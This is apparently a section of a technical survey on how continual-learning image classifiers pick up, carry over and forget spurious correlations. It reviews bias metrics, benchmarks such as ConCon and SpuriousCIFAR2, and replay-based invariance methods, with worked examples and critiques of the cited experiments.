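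High worst-group accuracy is good evidence against reliance, because a model that follows the spurious feature misclassifies images where that feature suggests the wrong class. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the worst group may contain difficult images or the model may have forgotten a whole class. Small groups also make the score noisy. In a group of 20 test images, one image changes the group's accuracy by five percentage points.

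### Changing only the spurious feature

Lee, Jung and Moon (2024), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, a later version of their 2023 paper, measure reliance with pairs of images that differ only in the spurious feature. Their bias-flipped misclassification rate (BMR) is

BMR(h) = (number of x with h(x) = y and h(x*) ≠ y) / (number of x with h(x) = y)

Here h is the model, y is the correct label, and x* is the image x with the spurious feature changed. One of the test sets contains every photograph once in colour and once in grey.

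As a worked example, take 50 cars and 50 bikes, each in both versions. In training, most cars were in colour and most bikes in grey. Suppose the model gets these numbers right:

| Class | In colour | In grey |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 50 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Bikes | 30 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

Of the model's 160 correct predictions, 40 become errors when the version changes (20 cars that lose their colour and 20 bikes that gain it), so the BMR is 40/160 = 25%. Overall accuracy is 80% in both versions, so the gap from removing colour would be zero.

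BMR isolates the effect of one feature better than the other measures, but it leaves out images that the model gets wrong at first. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) instead counts changes among all predictions, which would give 40% in the example. In its experiment, adding a small patch changed 33.5% of predictions for a model that had learned to use the patch, compared with 1.2% for a matched clean model.

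This kind of comparison is useful because BMR can be above zero without a spurious correlation. Lee and colleagues measured a BMR of 10.72% even after fine-tuning a model on two tasks with no colour bias. BMR is also undefined when a model makes no correct predictions on the first task, because the denominator is then zero. This happened with fine-tuning in one class-incremental experiment. Lee and colleagues plotted the result as 0%, which could be mistaken for an absence of bias, so BMR needs to be read alongside accuracy.

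For photographs of faces, it is hard to change the gender and nothing else. Lee and colleagues then use the difference of classwise accuracy (DCA), which compares different people with the same label:

DCA(h) = (1/|Y|) Σ_y max_{a,a′} |Acc(a, y) − Acc(a′, y)|

Y is the set of classes, and a and a′ are values of the spurious feature. In the example, each class has a 40-point gap between colour and grey, so the DCA is 40%. The same model has a BMR of 25%, so the two scales are not interchangeable.

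DCA is weaker evidence because the groups can differ in other ways. If the photographs of young men were blurrier than those of young women, DCA would rise even if the model did not rely on gender. DCA can also miss reliance when changes in opposite directions cancel out within a group.

### Accuracy on an unseen domain

Accuracy on a domain left out of training, as in DomainBed, is a reasonable measure of how well a model works under new conditions, but it is weak evidence about whether the model relies on a spurious feature. Domains differ in image style, noise, camera and mix of classes, and any of these differences can change the accuracy.

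Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs. The model relied on chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. Such a model could do well at a second hospital where most patients with collapsed lungs also had tubes, and still miss untreated patients.

Many benchmarks resemble this second hospital. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features. When these conditions hold, models with higher accuracy on ordinary test data should not reliably have higher accuracy on the new domain. In most of the leading benchmarks they examined, however, the two accuracies rose together, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". The likely reason is that the spurious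 correlation does not change in a way that harms the model. *Spawrious* (2023) gives the example of a satellite-image benchmark whose test images come from later years but do not reverse the correlations found in training.

Average accuracy over a test set can hide reliance on a spurious feature. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found subsets of standard test sets in which higher in-distribution accuracy predicted lower accuracy on the new domain. Their method searches for such subsets, so finding them is unsurprising, but the largest contained more than half of the test images, which is hard to dismiss.

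Whether ordinary and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together can depend on errors in the training labels as well as on the spurious feature. On coloured digits, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that the two rose together when few training labels were wrong, and moved in opposite directions when many were. On satellite images with noisy labels, they no longer moved in opposite directions if training stopped before the model had memorised the noise.

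Scores can also improve for reasons other than the method. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* suggests that recent gains may reflect stronger pretrained networks, and Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, warn that information about the test data may leak into the evaluation. A five-point rise on an unseen domain is therefore weak evidence that a model relies less on a spurious feature, unless the experimenter has identified the feature and shown that its relation to the label changes in that domain.

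### The Einstellung Rigidity Index

Most of these measures were made for a single model at a single moment. Gu and Shi (2025), in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, proposed an index designed for streams. They named it after the Einstellung effect in psychology, in which a familiar solution keeps people from finding a better one. The index compares a continual model (CL), which has already trained on an earlier task, with a model trained from scratch (S) on the new task only. It has three components:

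- *Adaptation delay:* AD = E_CL − E_S, where E is the first epoch at which accuracy on images with the spurious feature reaches a threshold.
- *Performance deficit:* PD = A_S − A_CL, where A is the final accuracy on those images.
- *Relative suboptimal feature reliance:* SFR_rel = Δ_CL − Δ_S, where Δ is a model's accuracy with the feature minus its accuracy with the feature masked.

The warning pattern is a strongly negative AD, a PD of zero or less, and a positive SFR_rel. Together, these values mean that the continual model learns faster than the scratch model and scores at least as well, but its score drops more when the feature is removed. This interpretation holds only if the feature helps the scratch model. If the feature hurts the scratch model, a positive SFR_rel means only that the feature hurts the continual model less.

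Gu and Shi tested the index on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. A network first learned eight broad classes with no added feature and then four new ones. Every image in two of the new classes had a 4 × 4-pixel magenta patch in the top-left corner. For the masked test, they painted a black square over the patch. They compared plain fine-tuning with four methods for reducing forgetting: online EWC, DER++ (a form of replay), gradient projection memory (which restricts the direction of updates) and deep generative replay (which replays artificial images). The table gives results for the two patched classes, averaged over four runs. Accuracies are in per cent, and the last three columns are in percentage points.

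| Method | Accuracy with patch | Accuracy with patch masked | Δ | PD | SFR_rel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 62.8 | 60.8 | 2.0 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | 60.0 | 69.5 | −9.5 | 2.8 | −11.5 |
| Online EWC | 60.6 | 69.1 | −8.5 | 2.2 | −10.5 |
| DER++ | 60.1 | 67.6 | −7.5 | 2.7 | −9.5 |
| Gradient projection memory | 60.2 | 69.4 | −9.2 | 2.6 | −11.2 |
| Deep generative replay | 38.1 | 50.2 | −12.1 | 24.7 | −14.1 |

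None of the methods shows the warning pattern. The patch lowered the accuracy of every continual model, and Gu and Shi conclude that it acted as a distraction rather than a shortcut. With the patch masked, all the continual models except deep generative replay beat the scratch model by about seven to nine points, similar to their lead on the two classes without patches. Most of them also reached moderate accuracy thresholds sooner. Deep generative replay never reached the main threshold of 60% within 50 epochs, so its adaptation delay is undefined.

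The paper's text contradicts these figures in places. One passage reports an average PD of −11 points for the continual learners, and another states that masking helped every model, including the one trained from scratch. The tabulated accuracies, deficits and reliance scores agree with one another, so they are safer to rely on.

The experiment is a weak test of the index. The patch appeared only in the second phase, so no model could carry over reliance on it from the first. Both patched classes had the same patch, which could separate them from the other two classes but not from each other. The scratch model's apparent reliance of two points is smaller than the standard deviation of its masked accuracy, 3.3 points. The 60% threshold is very close to most of the final scores, so small fluctuations determine when, or whether, a model crosses it.

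Gu and Shi acknowledge that they used one network type, small tasks and a conspicuous artificial patch in a fixed position. The index also requires the experimenter to know the spurious feature or guess where it is. The black square used as a mask may affect predictions, and Gu and Shi suggest checking this with masks of other colours, masks in random places and masks on unpatched classes.

### Scores taken along a stream

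On a stream, the time of measurement matters. Lesort tested networks after every epoch over ten tasks and found large swings. Even when every training image had a coloured square, the networks sometimes learned a good solution and then lost it. He therefore reports the average test accuracy after each task,

Ω = (1/T) Σₜ Aₜ

where T is the number of tasks. A model that scores 70% after each of nine tasks and 50% after the tenth has an Ω of 68% and a final score of 50%. The average is steadier, but it does not show whether the model was improving or getting worse.

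A model's ordinary accuracy can rise because it relies more on a shortcut. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) strengthened the link between trucks and the colour white in training data from 75% to 90%. Accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2%, but the detection score for trucks on an unbiased test set fell by 21%.

Measures of forgetting have the same weakness. Suppose a model learns the 90% coloured-digits environment and then the 80% one. If it uses only colour throughout, its accuracy on the first environment stays at 90%, so it has forgotten nothing. If it switches from colour to shape during the second task, its accuracy on the first falls to 75%, which the standard measure counts as 15 points of forgetting. Transfer scores on such data would also favour the colour rule, which scores 80% on the second environment without further learning.

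Online continual learning adds a shortcut unrelated to the images. Researchers often measure online accuracy by testing the model on the next few examples before training on them. Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* that this score can be very high when neighbouring examples have the same label. They built a "blind" classifier that predicts the most common recent label without using the image. It scored 50% on a stream of landmark photographs with 10,788 classes, where random guessing gets 0.01%, and 17% on a stream of 39 million photographs labelled by location.

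Neural networks can exploit the same pattern. Hammoud and colleagues trained only the last layer of a pretrained network on only the most recent examples. Its online accuracy on the landmarks was 82%, but at the end of the stream it classified 5% of test images from the whole stream correctly.

Their alternative, near-future accuracy, tests the model on an example S steps further ahead:

aₜ = 1 if fₜ(xₜ₊₁₊ₛ) = yₜ₊₁₊ₛ, and 0 otherwise

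The final score is the average over the stream of aₜ, the accuracy at step t. Each test example comes S steps after the latest training data, where S is the smallest gap at which a blind classifier, which never sees the images, does no better than chance. S was 256 for the landmarks and 16,384 for the locations. This gap removes the advantage from neighbouring labels. On the landmarks, it lowered the score of the network trained on recent examples by about 70 points. Networks trained on random samples from all past data scored about the same as before, and now scored higher than that network. A misleading background that persists for longer than S steps would still inflate the score.

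### Choosing hyperparameters in a stream

Every method in this field has settings, such as a penalty weight or buffer size. *A continual learning survey* (2019) points out that researchers often choose these settings with validation data from all tasks, which a real continual learner would not have. This can make the results too optimistic.

Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, tuned each class-incremental learning method on one stream and tested it on another with the same number of tasks and classes but different data. Over roughly 8,000 experiments, most leading methods failed to reproduce their reported performance, and several recent ones performed worse than older ones. Cha and Cho did not study spurious features, but the same risk applies to methods that add an invariance penalty to a continual learner and so have even more hyperparameters to tune.

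Lesort tuned the out-of-distribution methods in his comparison with five environments available at once, using about 100 runs for each method. He chose the settings for fine-tuning, and the general settings for replay, on a single task. The extra search makes it harder to blame careless tuning if an out-of-distribution method does poorly. But a stream does not provide five environments at once, so the settings chosen this way may not have suited it.

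The survey proposes a procedure that starts with the strongest protection against forgetting and relaxes it if the model cannot learn the new task well enough. The procedure uses only data from the new task, so it can be applied to a stream of tasks. However, it has the same weakness as training-domain selection, because a model that relies on colour still scores higher on held-out data from the new task than one that relies on shape.

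Lee and colleagues offer a partial solution. They tune GroupDRO on the first three tasks only, and choose its settings by BMR or DCA instead of accuracy. This requires labels for the spurious feature, and assumes that settings chosen early will still work when later tasks have different biases.

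## What ordinary continual learning does with spurious features

Ordinary continual learning methods are designed to preserve what a model has learned, which can include shortcuts. They are the baseline that a method adapting invariance penalties or worst-group training to a data stream has to outperform.

### How protection against forgetting can preserve a shortcut

The penalty in elastic weight consolidation (EWC) can keep a useless feature in the model. As a worked example, take the two-bit version of the coloured digits and suppose that the model has learned a colour weight c of 0.8. In the next task, colour is random. It then adds ½c² to the new loss, so fine-tuning would bring c down to zero. EWC adds (λ/2)F(c − 0.8)², where the Fisher value F is 1 in this simple model, and the lowest total is at

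c = 0.8 · λ/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, half the colour weight survives a task in which colour is useless. With λ = 9, 90% of it survives.

In a network with several layers, a weight's Fisher value also depends on how strongly later layers use its output. If later layers multiply the colour signal by 1 and the shape signal by 0.1, EWC penalises changes to the earlier colour weight 100 times as strongly as changes to the earlier shape weight. The network can still learn shape under this penalty, but it has difficulty unlearning colour. This explains Lesort's warning that EWC protects spurious features.

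Other methods try to prevent any rise in the loss on old data. By a common definition, a new example j interferes with an old example i if

∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ) · ∇L(xⱼ, yⱼ) < 0

A small training step of size η on example j changes the loss on example i by about −η times this product, so the step raises the old loss when the product is negative.

Lesort objects that a model sometimes has to raise the old loss to reach a better solution. In the worked example, the average old gradient is c − 0.8 and the average new gradient is c. Their product is negative as soon as c falls below 0.8, so a strict rule against interference would almost immediately stop the model from unlearning colour.

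He describes the necessary rise in loss as temporary. That is right if the good feature predicts the old labels as well as the shortcut did, as vehicle shape would for cars and bikes. In the coloured digits, the rise is permanent because shape predicts the labels less well than colour does. On the 90% environment, the lowest squared loss is 0.18 using only colour and 0.375 using only shape.

Replay has a similar weakness if the stored images contain the shortcut. Gu and Shi suggest that this could create a feedback loop, in which replaying those images keeps reinforcing the shortcut that the model already uses. Their experiment could not test this.

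### Bias transfer between two tasks

Lee and colleagues tested whether reliance on a spurious feature, which they call bias, spreads from one task to another. They used three datasets, one for each continual learning setting.

| Dataset | Setting | What the model predicts | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100S | task-incremental | ten object classes per task | colour or greyscale |
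| CelebA | domain-incremental | whether a face is young or old | gender |
| Split ImageNet-100C | class-incremental | ten object classes per task | noise added to one class |

Each dataset had seven bias levels, from 0 to 6. In Split CIFAR-100S, half the classes in a task appeared mostly in colour and the other half mostly in grey. The share of each class's images in its usual version rose from 50% at level 0 to 99% at level 6, in equal steps on a logarithmic scale. In the two-task face experiment, the level 6 data had 4,950 young women and 50 young men, with the proportions reversed for old faces. In Split ImageNet-100C, one class per task had noise on a share of its images that grew with the bias level, while each of the other classes had it on 1%.

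To measure forward transfer, Lee and colleagues trained one model on a task with bias level 6 and another on a task with bias level 0. Both models then learned the same unbiased second task. If the model trained at level 6 relied more on the spurious feature in the second task, the extra reliance must have come from its first task. To measure backward transfer, they kept the first task unbiased, varied the bias of the second, and tested the model on the first task.

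A method's settings affect how much it remembers, so a fair comparison has to take this into account. For two tasks, Lee and colleagues calculated

F = A(h₁, D₁) − A(h₂, D₁)
I = A(h₂*, D₂) − A(h₂, D₂)

A(h, D) is the accuracy of model h on test set D. The models h₁ and h₂ are the continual learner after the first and second tasks, and h₂* is a fine-tuned model. F measures forgetting, and I measures how far the method falls behind fine-tuning on the new task. A low F − I indicates stability, and a high one plasticity. Lee and colleagues varied each method's settings and compared biased and unbiased runs with similar values of F − I.

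Plain fine-tuning carried very little bias forward. On Split CIFAR-100S, the bias-flipped misclassification rate on the second task, averaged over four runs, was 11.53% after a biased first task and 10.72% after an unbiased one. A difference this small, 0.81 percentage points, is weak evidence by itself.

The methods that protect old knowledge carried more bias forward. They included EWC, replay, PackNet (which reserves part of the network for each task) and learning without forgetting (LWF, which penalises changes in the old model's outputs). For all of them, the gap in the bias measure between the biased and unbiased runs was larger than for fine-tuning, and it mostly grew as the settings favoured stability more. On the two object datasets, accuracy on the second task was similar in both runs, so a general loss of performance does not explain the gap there. On the face data, accuracy also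 differed, though by less than the bias measure.

The pattern reversed for backward transfer. Fine-tuning had the largest effect on the first task, and each method's effect grew as its settings favoured plasticity. PackNet had no backward transfer, because learning a second task does not change its predictions on the first. Making a model more plastic therefore reduces how much it carries old shortcuts into new tasks, but increases how much it applies new shortcuts to old ones.

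Lee and colleagues also found transfer from a task with a less extreme correlation (level 2), where about 63% of each class's images were in its usual version. A receiving task that was itself biased ended up with more bias and a larger gap. The researchers suggest that a model learns a new correlation with a feature more readily when it already relies on that feature.

They also compared the features that networks trained with EWC produced, just before the final layer, for colour and grey images of the second task. The two sets of features became less alike as the first task's bias and the strength of the EWC penalty increased. The carried-over bias was therefore present in the features as well as in the final classifier.

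Two further experiments used less artificial data. In one, the model trained on satellite images from 2010 and then on images from 2016 and 2017, and the region (America or Asia) correlated with the type of site (recreational facility or toll booth). In the other, the model trained on two text datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another, in which words such as "never" correlated with the label "contradiction". Both experiments showed forward and backward transfer that depended on stability and plasticity in a similar way, so the result is unlikely to be specific to grey photographs.

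### Bias over longer streams

Lee and colleagues trained models on a sequence of ten Split CIFAR-100S tasks. They biased only the first task and measured the effect on the tenth, then biased only the tenth and measured the effect on the first. Bias mostly transferred in both directions, despite the eight unbiased tasks in between. As in the two-task experiments, the forward effect was largest with settings that favoured stability, and the backward effect was largest with settings that favoured plasticity.

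Bias also accumulated across tasks. In sequences of five tasks trained with LWF, the flip rate on an unbiased last task rose as the number of earlier biased tasks increased from zero to four. On the face dataset, the first task linked age to gender and the second linked age to smiling. Models then trained on a third task with neither correlation mostly retained both biases. For EWC and LWF, the retained smiling bias was strongest at intermediate stability settings. Lee and colleagues think that the most stable settings kept the model from learning much of the second task's bias.

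They then ran full streams of tasks, ten for the objects and eight for the faces, with bias of varying strength. The results for the ordinary methods are a baseline for the adapted ones. All figures are percentages averaged over tasks, and lower is better for the two bias measures.

| Method | Objects: accuracy | Objects: flip rate | Faces: accuracy | Faces: DCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 20.5 | 52.9 | 94.6 | 27.0 |
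| EWC | 41.1 | 46.2 | 95.0 | 28.4 |
| LWF | 67.8 | 28.3 | 95.5 | 29.4 |
| Replay, smaller buffer | 61.3 | 29.2 | 94.8 | 27.1 |
| Replay, larger buffer | 67.9 | 25.6 | 94.9 | 27.3 |

The object experiments used Split CIFAR-100S, with buffers of 1,000 and 2,000 images. The face experiments used buffers of 160 and 320 images, and the label was now blond hair, which is naturally correlated with gender in the dataset.

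On the objects, methods that forgot less also had lower flip rates. Forgetting itself probably explains part of this. Fine-tuning classified only 20.5% of images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes, and a model that has forgotten most of its tasks may easily lose its few correct answers when the image changes. The faces are a cleaner comparison because every method had about 95% accuracy. There, no method had a lower DCA than fine-tuning, and the differences between methods were about as large as the variation between runs.

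### Forgetting a shortcut on purpose

If protecting old knowledge preserves shortcuts, some forgetting might be useful. Lesort notes that resetting some of a network's weights can let it replace a solution based on a spurious feature with a better one. *Learning without Prejudices* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "benign" forgetting, which removes a spurious correlation, from "malignant" forgetting, which removes useful knowledge.

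To prevent malignant forgetting, their method generates representations of earlier data for the model to train on. To encourage benign forgetting, it combines contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give related examples similar features, with artificial variations of the features. Jeon and colleagues report that the method was effective in several biased settings. According to Lee and colleagues, that work covered only domain-incremental streams. It also found that forgetting helped with local spurious features, whereas later data would not contradict a shortcut like colour in the coloured digits.

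Later methods have used the same idea. *BiasPruner* (Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues, 2024), developed for medical images, scores each unit of the network by how much it contributes to learning spurious features, removes the units with the highest scores, and preserves the remaining subnetwork for the task. *ErrorEraser* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats removing data bias in continual learning as a form of unlearning.

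It is difficult to remove the shortcut without damaging anything else. In *Issues for Continual Learning in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, Lee, Jung and Moon (2023) trained a model on an unbiased task and then on a heavily biased one. They then applied an existing debiasing method, which trains the network to give colour and grey images similar features. Bias on the second task fell with little change in accuracy, but accuracy on the first task dropped sharply.

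They conclude that naive debiasing inevitably causes forgetting, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. The debiasing step was another round of training aimed at the second task, and such training can cause forgetting whether or not it removes a shortcut. Testing whether removing the shortcut itself causes forgetting would require comparing the debiasing step with an equal amount of ordinary training on the same data.

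### Lower accuracy without forgetting

Local spurious features can lower accuracy even if the model forgets nothing. To show this, Lesort designed an experiment in which later training could not change anything the model had learned.

He took four image datasets (CIFAR-10, pets, flowers and birds) and divided the classes of each into five tasks. A pretrained network with frozen weights turned the images into features. For each task, he trained a linear classifier, or head, to distinguish only the classes in that task, then froze it too. He used no replay and no protection penalty.

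After the last task, he tested the same weights in two ways. In the multi-head test, the model was given the task each image came from and chose only among that task's classes. In the single-head test, it chose among all the classes. Accuracy was considerably lower in the single-head test, and forgetting cannot be the reason because no relevant weight had changed.

Part of the drop occurs because choosing among ten classes is harder than choosing between two. To estimate this part, Lesort used a classifier that averages the features of each class and assigns an image to the class with the nearest average. This classifier has no weights that could favour some features over others. Its accuracy also fell in the single-head test, but by much less.

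Another possible explanation is that some heads produce larger outputs than others and win the comparison for that reason alone. An ordinary linear layer calculates the output for class i as

oᵢ = ‖z‖ ‖Aᵢ‖ cos(z, Aᵢ) + bᵢ

where z is the image's feature vector, Aᵢ the weight vector for the class and bᵢ a constant. Lesort's second control drops ‖Aᵢ‖ and bᵢ, so neither can give a class an advantage. The gap was about the same as for the ordinary layer. He concludes that the heads had selected local spurious features.

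The controls are good evidence that greater difficulty and unequal output sizes are not the main causes. The nearest-average result also indicates that the frozen features contained information that the linear heads did not use well. These results do not quite establish that the heads relied on misleading features, because the outputs of different heads were never trained to be comparable. A head's training loss depends only on the differences between its own outputs. A head for cats and dogs can therefore separate the two perfectly while giving both classes a high output on a picture of a ship. Nothing in its training would correct this, and removing weight lengths and constants does not correct it either.

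One could call this a local solution, since the head learned only what its own task required, but it differs from using yellow to recognise cars. Lesort did not identify a feature that the heads relied on, or test whether changing one altered their predictions. His experiment is therefore strong evidence that forgetting is not the only cause of falling accuracy, but weaker evidence that spurious features are the other cause.

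*CafeBoost* (2023) describes a "task-induced bias" in class-incremental learning, which arises when each task contains its own set of classes. It argues that two mechanisms naturally reduce this bias in task-incremental and domain-incremental learning.

### The ConCon benchmark

A test with known spurious features avoids this uncertainty. *Where is the Truth?* (Busch, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) introduces one called ConCon, built from computer-generated pictures of four objects. The model has to decide whether a picture contains both a sphere and a small cube. This rule stays the same over three tasks, but each task also has an easier shortcut, which the paper calls a confounder. In the first task, every positive picture contains a blue object and no negative picture does. The confounder is a metal object in the second task and a large object in the third.

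The benchmark has two versions. In the disjoint version, each confounder appears only in the positive pictures of its own task, so the rule "blue, metal or large" gives the right answer in all three tasks without referring to spheres or cubes. In the strict version, each confounder can also appear in the positive and negative pictures of the other tasks, so this combined shortcut fails.

Busch and colleagues express the difference in logical terms. Let g be the true rule, c₁ to c₃ the confounders and r the rule that the model learns. To fit every picture in the strict version, r must satisfy

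g and (c₁ or c₂ or c₃) ⇒ r ⇒ g or (c₁ and c₂ and c₃)

So r can differ from g only on positive pictures with no confounder and negative pictures with all three. Any r that does differ must contain g as a part, which makes it more complicated than g. A model trained on all the data should therefore tend to find g. In the disjoint version, the right-hand side weakens to "g or c₁ or c₂ or c₃", which the combined shortcut satisfies.

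The table gives accuracies in per cent for a ResNet-18 image network, averaged over five runs. Clean pictures follow only the true rule, and guessing scores 50%.

| Training | Disjoint: first task at the end | Disjoint: clean pictures | Strict: first task at the end | Strict: clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 50.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| EWC | 50.1 | 47.7 | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| Replay, 100 pictures | 100.0 | 50.1 | 54.6 | 51.0 |
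| All earlier data kept | 100.0 | 49.9 | 85.9 | 72.6 |
| Joint training | 100.0 | 50.0 | 98.2 | 95.7 |

In the disjoint version, replay prevented forgetting completely, but the model did no better than guessing on clean pictures. Joint training failed in the same way, so learning the tasks in sequence did not cause the failure. The combined shortcut is spurious over the whole stream, much like colour in the coloured digits.

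In the strict version, the confounders are local spurious features. Joint training reached 95.7% on clean pictures, close to the 97.0% of a network trained directly on them. Replay scored 51.0%, but by the third task its buffer held only 100 of the 12,000 earlier training pictures. Replay did not prevent forgetting either.

More surprisingly, the network that kept all its earlier data scored 72.6%. During the third task it trained on the same pictures as the joint model, yet it scored 23 points lower. Busch and colleagues call this effect "insidious continual confounding" because it occurs only when the data arrive in sequence.

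Their own analysis suggests that overfitting was the immediate cause. The network finished with 99.7% accuracy on its training pictures but only 86% to 91% on new pictures from the same three tasks, so it had apparently memorised many of the pictures instead of learning the rule. The order of the data mattered, but the comparison does not show how much of the harm came from the early shortcuts and how much from continuing to train an already trained network. Repeating the sequence with three unconfounded tasks would help separate the two effects.

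The effect also depends on the model. Busch and colleagues tested a second system that first identifies the objects and their properties and then reasons about them. In the strict version, it scored 69.9% when it kept all the data and 70.8% under joint training, so the training order made almost no difference. With ordinary replay of 100 pictures, it scored only 61.2%.

### When plain replay is enough

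In principle, replay removes local correlations such as the one in Lesort's example of blue and yellow vehicles. The strict ConCon results show that buffer size matters, and that even storing all earlier data may not be enough if the network has already learned the shortcuts.

A model that can tell tasks apart can also retain a correlation that disappears when the data is pooled. Lee and colleagues tested this with two face datasets, one per task. In the first task, most young faces were female and most old faces were male. The second task reversed this, so gender did not predict age across the two tasks combined. The model used replay with the largest possible buffer.

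In one version, Lee and colleagues divided the faces between the tasks at random, apart from the gender bias. Replay worked well, with a DCA of 3.45% on the first task and 3.20% on the second. In the other version, people had closed mouths in the first task and slightly open mouths in the second. The DCA rose to 63.15% and 44.45%. The model had evidently learned one gender rule for closed mouths and the opposite rule for open ones.

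The reported accuracy hid this failure. It was 95.5% and 89.0% on the two tasks in the version with different mouths, but only 79.3% and 75.9% in the version where replay had removed the bias. The higher figures match a test with the same gender bias as the training data. If all four combinations of age and gender count equally, the published counts of right and wrong answers give 64.6% and 67.2% for the version with different mouths.

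Real tasks usually differ in more than their spurious correlation. For example, photographs from another year or hospital also look different. A network can use these differences to recognise the source of an image and choose the matching shortcut. Replay therefore works only if the buffer is balanced and the spurious feature is also uninformative about the label among images that otherwise look alike.

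Storing examples can itself introduce bias if they are poorly chosen. Capitani, Bonicelli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning*, report that biases in the training data can seriously impair continual learners by encouraging shortcuts. To counter this, they use the model's confidence in each example to decide what to store, so they do not need labels for the spurious feature.

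For the original coloured digits, plain replay is never enough, however large the buffer, because joint training with ERM relies on colour too.

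## Using replayed tasks as training environments

The simplest way to adapt an invariance or worst-group method to a stream of tasks is to keep the replay buffer, replace ERM with a multi-environment objective such as IRM or GroupDRO, and treat each replayed task as one environment.

### Why a comparison needs old data

A penalty that compares environments has no effect on an update that contains only one. For V-REx with m environments and an average risk of R̄, the penalty P and its gradient are

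P = (1/m) Σₑ (Rₑ − R̄)²
∇P = (2/m) Σₑ (Rₑ − R̄) ∇Rₑ

With a single environment, the mean risk R̄ equals that environment's risk R₁, so the V-REx variance penalty and its gradient are zero for every model. The update is therefore identical to fine-tuning, whatever the penalty weight. CORAL, MMD, Fishr and GroupDRO with environments as its groups also reduce to fine-tuning in this case.

In a single environment, the best ERM solution is also the best IRMv1 solution, whatever the value of λ. The IRMv1 penalty is above zero for most models even in one environment, but it is zero for a model with the lowest possible loss there, because rescaling that model's predictions cannot lower the loss.

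Alesiani, Yu and Yu (2021) ran IRM without replay on a stream of coloured digits in *Gated Information Bottleneck for Generalization in Sequential Environments*. Colour agreed with the label 60% of the time in the first environment, 90% in the last and 10% in the test. With two training environments, test accuracy was 24.8% for IRM and 24.4% for ERM, about as close as the derivation predicts. With six, it was 13.9% for IRM and 22.9% for ERM. The penalty can evidently change the course of training, here for the worse, even though it does not change the best solution for each environment.

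### How a buffer supplies the missing environments

The learner could write down its loss on each old task, but that number would soon be out of date, because every update changes the model. Stored examples let it recalculate the old losses with the current model. For V-REx, training on task t then works as follows:

1. Draw a batch from task t and a batch from the stored examples of each earlier task.
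2. Calculate a separate loss for each task, R₁ to R_t, with the current model.
3. Update the model to lower the sum of these losses plus β times their variance.
4. When the task ends, store a small random sample of its examples with the task's number.

Other objectives change only the third step. In the two-bit example, suppose the 80% environment is current and the 90% environment is in the buffer. A colour weight of 0.7 gives losses of 0.325 and 0.185 respectively, with a variance of 0.0049. Without the buffer, there would be only one loss, so the variance would be zero.

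A small buffer makes the losses on old tasks less reliable. With 200 stored images from the 90% environment, the measured agreement between colour and label has a standard error of about two percentage points. That is small compared with the ten-point difference between the coloured-digits environments, but it would hide a difference of one or two points. Memorisation is probably a bigger problem. The network sees the stored images repeatedly, so its loss on them can fall towards zero even if it would misclassify new images from the same task. The penalty would then compare memorised images with unfamiliar ones, and the difference would have little to do with colour.

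The environments also need to share their labels. If one contains only cars and the other only cats, matching their features makes it harder for the classifier to tell cars from cats. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) tested two feature-matching methods, CORAL and MMD, on a class-incremental stream of ten CIFAR-100 tasks, with generated images of old classes and real images of new ones. Accuracy was 46.34% with CORAL and 52.81% with MMD, both well below that of the paper's own method. Replayed tasks therefore work best as environments in domain-incremental streams, where all tasks have the same labels.

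### The SpuriousCIFAR2 experiment

Lesort tested this approach in 2022 on a stream of ten tasks that he called SpuriousCIFAR2. He grouped the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two new classes, means of transport (cars, trucks, ships, aeroplanes and horses) and other animals (birds, cats, dogs, deer and frogs). For each task he drew a random colour for each of the two classes and placed a 2 × 2-pixel square of that colour at a random position in each training image. All ten tasks used the same photographs, so only the squares changed. The test images had no squares.

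He compared adapted versions of IRM, IB-ERM, IB-IRM, GroupDRO and spectral decoupling with plain replay and fine-tuning. All except fine-tuning had a buffer of 100 images per class. He left out EWC and methods with separate parameters because he thought a model had to compare data from different tasks to stop relying on the squares.

Lesort tuned the adapted methods on five environments at once, with squares on 75% of the images. He searched the hyperparameter ranges from DomainBed and used a Bayesian search for the learning rate. He chose the buffer size using a stream of five tasks, also with squares on 75% of the images. He then ran the main experiment with squares on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training images.

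The table lists the methods with the highest average test accuracy over the ten tasks. The middle columns were calculated for the full CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images. If an image has no square, the colour-only rule guesses.

| Images with a square | Images without one, per task | Training accuracy of colour alone | Best methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 100% | IB-ERM, spectral decoupling, GroupDRO |
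| 75% | 12,500 | 87.5% | replay, fine-tuning |
| 50% | 25,000 | 75% | replay, fine-tuning |
| 25% | 37,500 | 62.5% | replay, fine-tuning |

At 100%, IB-ERM, spectral decoupling and GroupDRO beat both baselines, while IRM and IB-IRM did very poorly. Lesort judged even the three better methods to be far from a satisfactory accuracy. A network he trained on the same two classes without squares reached 96.73%.

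At 75% and below, the adapted methods did not improve results enough to justify their added complexity. This is fairly strong evidence against them at 75%, since Lesort had tuned them at that level, though not on a stream.

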